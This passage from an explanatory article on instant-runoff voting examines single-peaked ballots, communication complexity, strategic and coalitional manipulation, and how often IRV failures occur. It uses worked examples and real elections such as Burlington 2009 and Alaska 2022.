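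McCune and Wilson also examined 361 real single-winner elections, reducing each to its last three candidates. Twelve (3.3%) were open to negative participation, compared with two documented no-show paradoxes. Among the 26 elections in which IRV and plurality chose different winners, 46% were open to it. They describe this as a downside of one of IRV's advantages, its ability to elect a more deserving candidate than the one with the most first-place votes.

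Some of these cases would require an implausible change in turnout. In the 2023 election for Ward 8 of the Minneapolis city council, Andrea Jenkins narrowly beat Soren Stevenson, and Terry White came third with 668 first-place votes. Stevenson could have won if between 2,924 and 3,389 more people had voted and ranked White first and Stevenson last, but the election had only 7,899 voters. In a 2022 Oakland school board race with 26,432 voters, 38 additional voters would have been enough.

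## Do the conditions make the method easier to run or harder to manipulate?

Single-peaked ballots make IRV easier to run because officials need less information from voters to find the winner. But none of the three conditions protects IRV from strategic voting. For example, in the 100-voter election, four of R's supporters can get a result they prefer by ranking C first, and their new ballots still fit the line.

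### Asking only what the count needs

An IRV count uses only part of a complete ranking. Rather than collect complete rankings, officials could ask all voters for their favourite and then, after each elimination, ask only the eliminated candidate's supporters for their next choice. Conitzer and Sandholm described this procedure in 2005. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, work out how many bits voters have to communicate in the worst case, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

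Naming one of m candidates takes about log<sub>2</sub> m bits, so n voters need n log<sub>2</sub> m bits to name their favourites. When j candidates remain, the one with the fewest votes has at most n/j supporters, because the lowest total cannot exceed the average. If each of these supporters has to name a next choice, the total is at most about

n log<sub>2</sub> m × (1 + 1/m + 1/(m−1) + … + 1/3).

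The fractions add up to roughly the logarithm of m, so the total is on the order of n(log m)².

On single-peaked ballots, an eliminated candidate's votes can pass only to the nearest remaining candidate on either side. If officials know the axis, these voters need only say "left" or "right", which takes one bit. The total is then at most

n log<sub>2</sub> m + n/m + n/(m−1) + … + n/3.

The sum stops at n/3 because no more questions are needed once two candidates remain. There are fewer than n ln m follow-up answers, so the total is on the order of n log m.

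De Panafieu and colleagues give an example with 18 voters and five candidates, here called a to e from left to right:

1. All the voters name their favourites, using 3 bits each. The totals are 4 for a, 2 for b, 5 for c, 4 for d and 3 for e.
2. b goes out. Both supporters say "left", which gives a 6 votes.
3. e goes out. Officials ask nobody, because votes from the end of the axis can only pass to d, who now has 7.
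4. c goes out. Two supporters say "left" and three say "right", and d beats a by 10 to 8.

The voters send 54 + 2 + 5 = 61 bits. Complete single-peaked ballots would take 72 bits, because each voter needs 4 bits to pick one of 16 possible rankings. Elkind and colleagues describe a simple way to collect such a ballot: ask which of the two end candidates the voter likes less, put that candidate last, and repeat with the rest.

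The saving is small with few candidates. The table shows the largest number of bits per voter that each procedure can require:

| Candidates | Any ranking, in full | Any ranking, next choices as needed | Single-peaked, in full | Single-peaked, "left" or "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 22 | 7.3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 525 | 22.6 | 99 | 10.7 |

If officials knew every candidate's position on a line, they could record a full 1-Euclidean ballot in very few bits. With ten candidates, at most 46 rankings are possible, so 6 bits are enough. The same is true of single-crossing ballots if officials know the set of possible rankings in advance.

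Condorcet methods benefit even more from single-peakedness. With an odd number of voters, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so officials can stop after asking each voter for their favourite. Without any restriction on preferences, Condorcet methods such as Copeland's need on the order of nm log m bits of information from n voters ranking m candidates.

De Panafieu and colleagues think that questioning voters during the count is unrealistic in large political elections, because people would have to stay online or reconnect, but that it may suit small ones. Limiting ballot length also reduces the information voters provide, but it can change the winner. Questioning voters during the count always finds the winner that complete ballots would produce.

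### Why no procedure can do much better

De Panafieu and colleagues use a "fooling set" to show that voters cannot communicate much less and still determine the winner. A fooling set is a collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but for any two of them, taking some voters' ballots from one and the rest from the other can produce a different winner.

Suppose the voters sent the same messages in two of these profiles. Each voter's messages depend only on that voter's ballot and the earlier messages, so the voters would also send the same messages in every mixture of the two profiles. Officials would then announce the same winner each time and be wrong at least once. Each profile in the set therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and distinguishing F profiles takes at least log<sub>2</sub> F bits.

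In a small example with 12 voters, three cast each of the ballots a b c d, b a c d, c b a d and d c b a. When candidates tie for last place, the one furthest to the right is eliminated. d goes out first and its three votes go to c. Then b goes out and its three votes go to a, which ties with c and wins on the tie-break. If one of d's supporters casts b a c d instead, the first-round totals for a, b, c and d are 3, 4, 3 and 2. Then d goes out, followed by a, and b, which that voter prefers to a, beats c by 7 to 5.

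There are 369,600 ways to distribute the original 12 ballots among the voters. Given any two of these distributions, candidate a can be made to lose by changing one of the two so that some voter has the ballot they hold in the other. Every procedure therefore needs at least 19 bits in the worst case. In general, the logarithm of the number of distributions is about n log m, which matches the number of bits the "left or right" procedure uses, up to a constant factor.

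For unrestricted ballots, a similar set gives a minimum on the order of n(log m)². This answers a question that Conitzer and Sandholm left open and shows that the reduction comes from single-peakedness.

### Strategic ranking on a line

In the 100-voter election, L wins with sincere ballots, and R's supporters get their last choice. Suppose four of them rank C R L instead of R C L. L then has 38 first places, C has 32 and R has 30. IRV eliminates R, and C beats L by 62 to 38. All of R's supporters now get their second choice.

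This works with any number of voters from 4 to 34. Abstaining requires seven and is riskier, because it fails if too many voters do it. The new ballots are among the four single-peaked rankings on the axis L C R, so the profile still meets all three conditions.

The same strategy works whenever IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner, however many candidates there are. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner, and if all of these voters rank the Condorcet winner first, that candidate wins in the first round.

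Strategic voters can also defeat a Condorcet winner. Suppose L has 45 supporters, R has 27 and C has 28, half of whom rank L second. IRV eliminates R and elects C by 55 to 45. But if two of L's supporters put their last choice first and vote R C L, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and L beats R by 57 to 43. The strategy works if two to eight of L's supporters use it. With nine, L and R tie, and with 10 to 16, R wins.

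### Why the median rule is safe

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting method with at least three possible winners is sometimes open to strategic voting, unless it uses chance or gives one voter all the power. Their theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, the median rule, which asks voters for their favourites and elects the median one, is not open to strategic voting.

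To move the result from w to a candidate further left, at least one voter whose favourite is w or further right must name someone to the left of w. That voter prefers w to every candidate on its left, so the change would leave them worse off. The same argument applies in the other direction, so neither a single voter nor a group can gain by misreporting their favourites. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that every method with this property that treats voters equally and uses only their favourites is also a median, sometimes with fixed extra votes added.

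If every ballot has to fit the axis and the number of voters is odd, any method that elects Condorcet winners gives the same result as the median rule and is equally safe from manipulation. This guarantee disappears if voters may submit any ranking, even when their true preferences are single-peaked. In the example with 45, 28 and 27 supporters, suppose all of L's supporters rank L R C. R then beats C by 72 to 28, C beats L by 55 to 45, and L beats R by 59 to 41. Maximin elects L because L's one defeat is the narrowest of the three.

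Requiring ballots to fit the axis would stop this, because L C R is the only single-peaked ballot that starts with L. It would not prevent manipulation under IRV, where L's supporters can succeed with the single-peaked ballot R C L. Enforcing the requirement would also require agreement on the axis before the election.

Even if the median rule is safe from manipulation, a single-peaked electorate may have to use another rule. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Shield that Never Was* that voting rules are usually fixed in advance, and people cannot replace them whenever they suspect that preferences are single-peaked.

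### How hard is it to find a strategic ballot?

Computer scientists have proposed that a method could be safe in practice if voters cannot work out how to manipulate it. Deciding whether even one voter can manipulate IRV is NP-complete when ballots are unrestricted and there is no limit on the number of candidates, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, proved that manipulating a weighted vote can remain hard on single-peaked ballots with only three candidates. In a weighted vote, such as one at a shareholder meeting, one person's ballot can count many times. To choose its ballots, a manipulating group may have to solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

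For example, take the list 1, 2, 3 and the axis a b c. The other voters' ballots have weight 17 for b c a, 12 for a b c and 12 for c b a. Three manipulators with weights 2, 4 and 6, twice the numbers on the list, want c to win. They have to eliminate b, so a and c each need at least 18. Their total weight is 12, so they must give exactly 6 to each. The voter with weight 6 can rank a first while the other two rank c first. Then b is eliminated with 17, and c beats a by 35 to 18. If the list were 1, 1, 4 instead, no equal split would exist and b would win.

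Faliszewski and colleagues found that many other manipulation problems that are hard in general become easy on single-peaked ballots, but Walsh's hardness result for IRV still holds. It offers little protection in an ordinary election, however, because every vote has the same weight. A group then needs to decide only how many members cast each ballot, and with three candidates, single-peaked preferences allow just four ballots. *When are elections with few candidates hard to manipulate* makes the general point that such hardness results matter less when there are few candidates, and gives an algorithm for manipulation by a single voter under IRV.

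A single voter can easily check whether manipulating IRV is possible if their ballot must fit known candidate positions on a line. With ten candidates, the voter can run the count for each of the 46 possible ballots. If the ballot only has to be single-peaked, there are 512 possibilities, and the number doubles with each extra candidate. There seems to be no published result on whether manipulating IRV stays hard on single-peaked ballots when voters have equal weights and there are many candidates.

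Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that manipulation is hard in typical elections. In experiments without such restrictions, Walsh (2009, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*) could almost always quickly find a single voter's successful strategy or prove that none existed. R's supporters in the 100-voter election can find theirs without a computer, because they only have to expect that R will lose to L and that C would not.

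### How often can a coalition succeed?

Researchers usually call an election manipulable if some group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, found that no group could manipulate IRV in 95.9% of profiles based on Netflix film ratings and 96.3% of profiles based on American elections. Earlier studies of real and randomly generated ballots found IRV and its close variants among the most resistant methods.

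Durand explains this with the "Super Condorcet Winner", a candidate who has more than an average share of first places in every group of candidates that includes them. This means more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. IRV always elects such a candidate, c, and no coalition can prevent it. Suppose a coalition wants d to win instead. While d remains in the race, every voter who likes c best of the remaining candidates prefers c to d, so they are not in the coalition and their votes still count for c. c therefore keeps an above-average share and cannot be eliminated.

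About 94% of the Netflix profiles and 96% of the election profiles had a Super Condorcet Winner. Such winners can be much rarer when voters and candidates are placed on a line. If voters are spread evenly, a candidate with rivals on both sides can be a Super Condorcet Winner only if the nearest rival on each side are more than two-thirds of the line apart. With three randomly placed candidates, 72% of elections have a Super Condorcet Winner, but with ten, fewer than 1% do. Some elections without one are still safe from manipulation.

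For three candidates and single-peaked ballots, a coalition can succeed in only two situations, ties aside. One is a center squeeze. The other is when C wins with less than a third of the first places, and one end candidate's supporters can lend enough votes to the other end to eliminate C and still win the final round. This gives the following rates for very large electorates:

| Ballots | Open to a coalition |
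|---|---|
| **Any ranking** | |
| Each voter picks a ranking at random | 16.9% |
| Every division of the voters equally likely | 11% |
| **Single-peaked** | |
| Every division of the voters equally likely | 6.5% |
| Walsh's method | 0 |
| Conitzer's method | 33% to 50% |
| Evenly spread voters, random candidate positions | 24.1% |

Single-peakedness can make IRV more or less vulnerable to manipulation than it is with unrestricted ballots. As with the no-show paradox, the effect depends on how much first-place support the centrist has. When voters are evenly spread, plurality is more vulnerable than IRV, at 38.9%, while the median rule can never be manipulated.

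One-dimensional electorates can be an exception to IRV's good record of resisting manipulation, particularly in comparison with other methods. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and found IRV and its variants generally the most resistant, but said this conclusion "seems to fail when the culture is single-peaked". *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) found IRV less manipulable than plurality and the other systems it studied. The main opportunity for manipulation came when three candidates remained, which is also when a center squeeze can occur.

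The recent theory does not contradict this, because its models have no left-right axis. In Durand's model, some share of voters hold one particular ranking and the rest choose theirs at random. With five candidates and a very large electorate, plurality becomes safe from coalitions once that share exceeds 23%, and a two-round runoff once it exceeds 9%. For IRV, any share above zero is enough. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) proves that even when everyone chooses at random, the chance that a coalition can manipulate IRV does not approach 100% as the electorate grows. For a two-round runoff with four or more candidates, it does.

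They also suggest reading these rates as a measure of regret after the election, since large groups of voters may struggle to coordinate. R's supporters in the 100-voter election would regret their votes on seeing the results, because a few of them could have prevented L's victory by ranking C first.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extends the comparison to most standard ranked voting methods. In the Netflix data, coalitions could manipulate IRV in fewer than 12% of profiles for every number of candidates from 3 to 11. Durand leaves models that place voters and candidates in a space to future work, so these results do not show how IRV compares on a line with many candidates.

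## Do real ballots meet the conditions?

Large real elections are almost never exactly single-peaked or single-crossing, and those with many candidates are usually far from it. Three-candidate races can come much closer. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, 94% of the voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates gave rankings that fit a single axis. IRV's failures are also rare, occurring in about 1% to 2% of elections without a first-round majority. But the two best-known failures, in Burlington and Alaska, happened in electorates that fit an axis fairly well.

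### Why a few odd ballots are enough

In a three-candidate election, three voters who each rank a different candidate last are enough to break single-peakedness, however many other people vote. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of casting a ballot that does not fit the axis, the chance that all the ballots fit is about 1 in 22,000. Single-crossing is just as easy to break, because any five different rankings of three candidates violate it.

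*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) proves that an election with random rankings is very unlikely to be single-peaked. For three candidates and n voters, the chance is 3(2/3)<sup>n</sup> − 3(1/3)<sup>n</sup>, which is 5.2% for ten voters and about 0.01% for 25.

Voters can have good reasons to cast ballots that don't fit the axis. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) describes candidates who have no "correct place" on any axis, such as those from a little-known new party or those who care mainly about an issue the other candidates ignore. One such candidate can lead many voters to cast ballots that don't fit, even if everyone agrees on the order of the other candidates along the axis.

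### Tests on large collections

The broadest test covers mostly non-political rankings. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings from sports results, music charts and comparisons of cities, countries and universities. They drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters from each of 12 datasets. Only 1.3% of these 6,000 elections were single-peaked and 2.3% were single-crossing. All the single-crossing elections and all but two of the single-peaked ones came from weekly rankings of professional fighters, which hardly change from week to week.

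Most of the other elections were far from meeting either condition. The table shows how many of the 30 voters one would have to delete:

| Share of elections that would then meet the condition | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 voters | 17 voters |
| 50% | 23 voters | 20 voters |

Deleting candidates instead helps only slightly more. Removing up to four of the 15 candidates was enough in about 15% of elections, and removing up to ten was enough in 56%. In the elections closest to meeting the conditions, voters usually nearly agreed with one another rather than splitting into a left, a right and a centre.

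Boehmer and Schaar also cite two earlier tests on human preferences. One found no sign of such restrictions in five-candidate elections of the American Psychological Association. The other found that 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections based on Netflix ratings were single-peaked.

The political evidence is no more favourable when there are many candidates. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Boutilier and colleagues (2013) searched for the axis that fit the most voters in each of two Dublin constituencies at the 2002 Irish general election. The best axis fit fewer than 2.9% of voters in Dublin West and fewer than 0.4% in Dublin North. Allowing several kinds of exception at once raised these figures to only about 50% and 25%.

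Two axes did much better, fitting 65.7% and 47.3% of voters without exceptions. In the two-axis version, a voter must rank candidate x above candidate y if x lies inside the rectangle that has the voter's favourite and y at opposite corners. Sui and colleagues conclude that the Irish voters were nearly single-peaked in two dimensions.

But the two-dimensional condition is very weak. Elkind and colleagues prove that every election with up to four candidates meets a version of it. For example, if four candidates are at (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3), none of them lies in a rectangle with two others at opposite corners, so voters may rank them in any order. Sui and colleagues give a five-candidate example that allows 96 of the 120 possible rankings, while a single axis allows 16. Two-dimensional single-peakedness also does not rule out majority cycles, so a good fit in two dimensions gives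 little of the protection that a single axis would.

*Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) compares elections by how often each candidate appears at each position on the ballots. It includes elections from Ireland, Glasgow and Aspen, Colorado, and from trade unions and non-profit organisations. On the map, most of these political elections lie near ones from the Mallows model, in which every voter starts from the same ranking and departs from it at random. They also lie near simulated elections in which voters and candidates differ on many dimensions. However, the map does not test for single-peakedness. Szufa and colleagues also had to fill in many incomplete ballots, sometimes at random, which can hide a pattern.

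IRV cannot elect the candidate with the most last places if ballots are complete and single-peaked. McCune and Wilson filled in short ballots, reduced each election to its last three candidates, and found that the candidate with the most last places won in 101 of 1,128 Scottish elections and in some of the Australian and American ones. The ballots in those reduced elections therefore cannot be single-peaked. The Scottish number falls to 38 if each party keeps only one candidate, so some of these cases come from parties that ran several.

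### Burlington, 2009

Burlington's mayoral election had three main candidates: Bob Kiss, a Progressive; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. The natural axis runs from Kiss through Montroll to Wright. Leaving out the minor candidates, the city's ballots were:

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | | 2,043 | **371** | 568 |
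| Montroll | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 |
| Wright | **495** | 1,513 | | 1,289 |

The bold figures are the ballots that put Montroll last, which do not fit the axis. Miller notes that some Progressives preferred the Republican to the Democrat, and some Republicans preferred the Progressive to the Democrat. Together these make up 866 of 8,833 ballots, or 9.8%. A ballot with only one name fits any axis, so a stricter measure excludes those ballots. Of the 6,521 voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates, 13.3% put Montroll last. If voters ranked the candidates at random, about a third would put him last.

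Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, Kiss had 2,982 and Montroll had 2,554, so IRV eliminated Montroll, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, so his elimination was a center squeeze. Wright was a spoiler, because Montroll would have won if Wright had not run.

Extra support could also have made Kiss lose. Suppose the 495 voters who ranked Wright first, Kiss second and Montroll third, along with 250 of those who listed only Wright, had put Kiss first and Wright second. Wright would have dropped to 2,552 votes, two behind Montroll. IRV would then have eliminated Wright, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,727.

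The no-show paradox did not occur on the ballots as cast. Montroll would have survived the first round only if at least 744 of Wright's supporters had stayed at home. But if 590 or more of the Wright supporters who ranked Montroll second had stayed at home, Montroll could not have beaten Kiss. Had everyone who listed only Wright also ranked Montroll second, any group of 744 to 1,878 of Wright's supporters could have gained by abstaining.

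### Alaska, August 2022

In Alaska, the natural axis runs from the Democrat, Mary Peltola, through Nick Begich to Sarah Palin, the Republican further from the centre. Graham-Squire and McCune give these ballots, without write-in candidates:

| First choice | Peltola second | Begich second | Palin second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | | 47,407 | **4,647** | 23,733 |
| Begich | 15,478 | | 27,070 | 11,262 |
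| Palin | **3,659** | 34,078 | | 21,237 |

Only 8,306 voters put Begich last, which is 4.4% of all ballots and 6.3% of those with at least two names. Palin was put last by 62,885 voters and Peltola by 61,148, so no other axis fits the ballots nearly as well.

Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes, so this was another center squeeze, with Palin as the spoiler. The election was also open to an upward monotonicity failure and to the no-show paradox. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola had stayed at home, IRV would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by about 82,500 to 79,400. Any number from about 5,200 to 8,400 would have had the same result. Begich would also have won if about 2,600 of these voters had ranked him first.

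There was no downward monotonicity failure. Neither Begich nor Palin could have won by moving down on some ballots.

### Which results survive small violations?

The odd ballots did not cause the failures in Burlington and Alaska. Without them, both elections are single-peaked, but IRV eliminates the same candidates and elects the same winners. Begich is still last in Alaska, 1,505 votes behind Palin, and Montroll is still last in Burlington, though only 57 votes behind Kiss. Deleting the odd ballots also makes the no-show paradox possible in Burlington, because it cuts Wright's lead over Montroll from 743 votes to 248.

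The guarantee of a Condorcet winner is fairly robust to ballots that don't fit the axis. Adding k such ballots to a single-peaked election changes each head-to-head margin by at most k votes, so a Condorcet winner who leads every rival by more than k remains the Condorcet winner. In Burlington, Montroll's smaller head-to-head margin among the ballots that fit the axis is 1,456 votes, and 866 ballots don't fit. In Alaska, Begich's smaller margin among the ballots that fit is 16,748 votes, and 8,306 don't fit.

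Spanjaard and Weng, in *Single-peakedness Based on the Net Preference Matrix*, propose a weaker condition that ignores odd ballots if others cancel them out. A profile meets it if some single-peaked profile would produce the same head-to-head margins. With three candidates on the axis L C R, this requires L's margin over C to be no larger than L's margin over R, which must be no larger than C's margin over R. If we treat unlisted candidates as tied for last, both elections have this pattern:

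| | L over C | L over R | C over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington | −590 | 250 | 929 |
| Alaska | −8,442 | 5,221 | 37,596 |

The pattern rules out a majority cycle but not a center squeeze, which depends on first-place votes as well as pairwise margins.

The result about last places also nearly holds. Suppose a share v of complete ballots puts the central candidate last, where v is less than a third. If IRV elects the candidate with the most last places, that candidate must be last on between (1 − v)/2 and 1/2 of the ballots. Below that range, the other end candidate would have more last places. A candidate who is last on more than half the ballots is the Condorcet loser, and IRV can't elect them. When v is 6.3%, the range is only 46.9% to 50%.

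The rule that an eliminated candidate's votes go only to their neighbours on the axis weakens in a similar way. If k ballots don't fit the axis, at most k votes can go to other candidates in any round. A candidate who is not a neighbour can therefore overtake the leader after the first elimination only if they were fewer than k votes behind.

Other guarantees can fail when a larger minority of ballots don't fit the axis. With three candidates and single-peaked ballots, no loser could have won by being ranked lower on some ballots. That guarantee failed in the 2020 election for District 7 of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. After four eliminations, Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes, Myrna Melgar had 11,652 and Vilaska Nguyen had 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370.

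Graham-Squire and McCune suppose that 800 voters who ranked Engardio, Nguyen, Melgar had swapped their top two choices. Melgar would then have been eliminated instead, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. On their figures, the failure occurs only if between 798 and 802 of these voters switch. Melgar fits best in the middle of the axis, but 20.3% of the voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates put Melgar last, including all 800 who switch.

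### How often do the failures occur?

In Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 American elections without a first-round majority, IRV passed over the Condorcet winner only in Burlington and Alaska, a rate of 1.1%. They put upward monotonicity failures at 1.6%. A review by McCune and Graham-Squire gives slightly higher rates for such elections: 2.2% for upward failures, 1.6% for downward failures and 0.5% for the no-show paradox. It lists five documented American cases:

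| Election | Monotonicity failure | No-show paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Upward | |
| San Francisco, District 7, 2020 | Downward | |
| Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021 | Upward and downward | |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Upward | Yes |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Upward and downward | |

These rates depend heavily on which elections one counts. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a study of elections in San Francisco and Alameda County, California, and in Burlington. It found one upward failure, which is 0.7% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went to a second round and 7.7% of the 13 that were competitive races between three candidates. The study did not find any no-show paradoxes.

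McCune and Wilson's 2026 collection is larger, with 401 American, 325 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections. After they reduced each election to three candidates, more than 99% had a Condorcet winner. They also searched for unpopular winners and found two more cases in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner: the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, which filled more than one seat. They interpret both as center squeezes.

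The most detailed count of monotonicity problems in Scotland covers 1,079 local elections. McCune and Graham-Squire found some kind of anomaly in 62 of them, or 5.7%. This is not a failure rate for IRV, because 1,049 of the elections filled several seats under a related method. The total also includes a problem that cannot occur with a single seat, where a candidate wins when there are fewer seats but loses when there are more.

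Majority cycles are rare in real elections, even though real ballots violate the conditions that would rule them out, such as exact single-peakedness. McCune and Wilson calculate that 6.25% of three-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner if every division of the voters among the possible rankings were equally likely, and report that the share in real elections is close to zero. Elkind and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar findings.

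The pattern is less reliable outside politics. In Boehmer and Schaar's collection, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and IRV elected that candidate in 94% of those. When the "voters" were measures of quality of life in cities, only 37% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and IRV elected that candidate in 60% of those.

### Why are the rates in simulations so much higher?

The simulated and observed rates do not cover the same kinds of election, because Graham-Squire and McCune left out those with a first-round majority, where none of these failures can occur. When voters are spread evenly along a line and three candidates take random positions, exactly half of the races have a first-round majority. Leaving those out doubles the simulated rates and makes the gap even wider. All figures are percentages:

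| | Line, all races | Line, no first-round majority | 182 American elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV passes over the Condorcet winner | 19.4 | 38.9 | 1.1 |
| Upward monotonicity failure | 6.9 | 13.9 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| No-show paradox | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0.5 |

Mohsin's simulations with equally spaced candidates gave still higher no-show rates, up to 97.9% with ten candidates.

The remaining gap probably exists mainly because few real elections have three strong candidates. A center squeeze happens only when two rivals each have more first places than the centrist, so neither rival can be weak. Simulations that place candidates at random or at equal distances often produce such races, but in real elections the third candidate is often far behind.

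The 2023 race in Ward 8 of Minneapolis is typical in this respect. After one elimination, Soren Stevenson had 3,640 votes, Andrea Jenkins had 3,591 and Terry White had 668. The best axis puts Jenkins in the middle, but 18.0% of the voters who ranked at least two of the three put Jenkins last. These ballots therefore fit an axis less well than those in Burlington or Alaska. White had so few votes that Jenkins was safe from a center squeeze, and IRV eliminated White and elected Jenkins, the Condorcet winner.

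Failures are more common in closer real contests. The rate of 7.7% in competitive three-candidate races rests on a single election, but it is much nearer to the simulated rates. McCune and Graham-Squire also cite an estimate that 20% of past French presidential elections were probably susceptible to a monotonicity failure under the two-round runoff, a method similar to IRV. These elections often have several strong candidates.

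Incomplete ballots also lower the observed rates. In Burlington, 26% of voters listed only one of the three main candidates, and in Alaska 30% did. Missing second choices can prevent a no-show paradox, as they did in Burlington, and can also hide a Condorcet winner. In Alaska, Begich beat Peltola head-to-head on the ballots only because 34,078 of Palin's 58,974 supporters ranked him second. If 8,500 of those 34,078 had listed only Palin, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, and researchers would have counted the election as a success for IRV.

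Another possible reason is that real opinion has more than one dimension, as the Dublin ballots suggest. This could prevent some center squeezes, because voters at one end would not all rank the same candidate second. Among the four American elections examined here, Alaska's had the ballots closest to a single axis and the most kinds of failure. But extra dimensions alone do not make IRV safe, since Ornstein and Norman's two-dimensional simulations had high rates of monotonicity failure.
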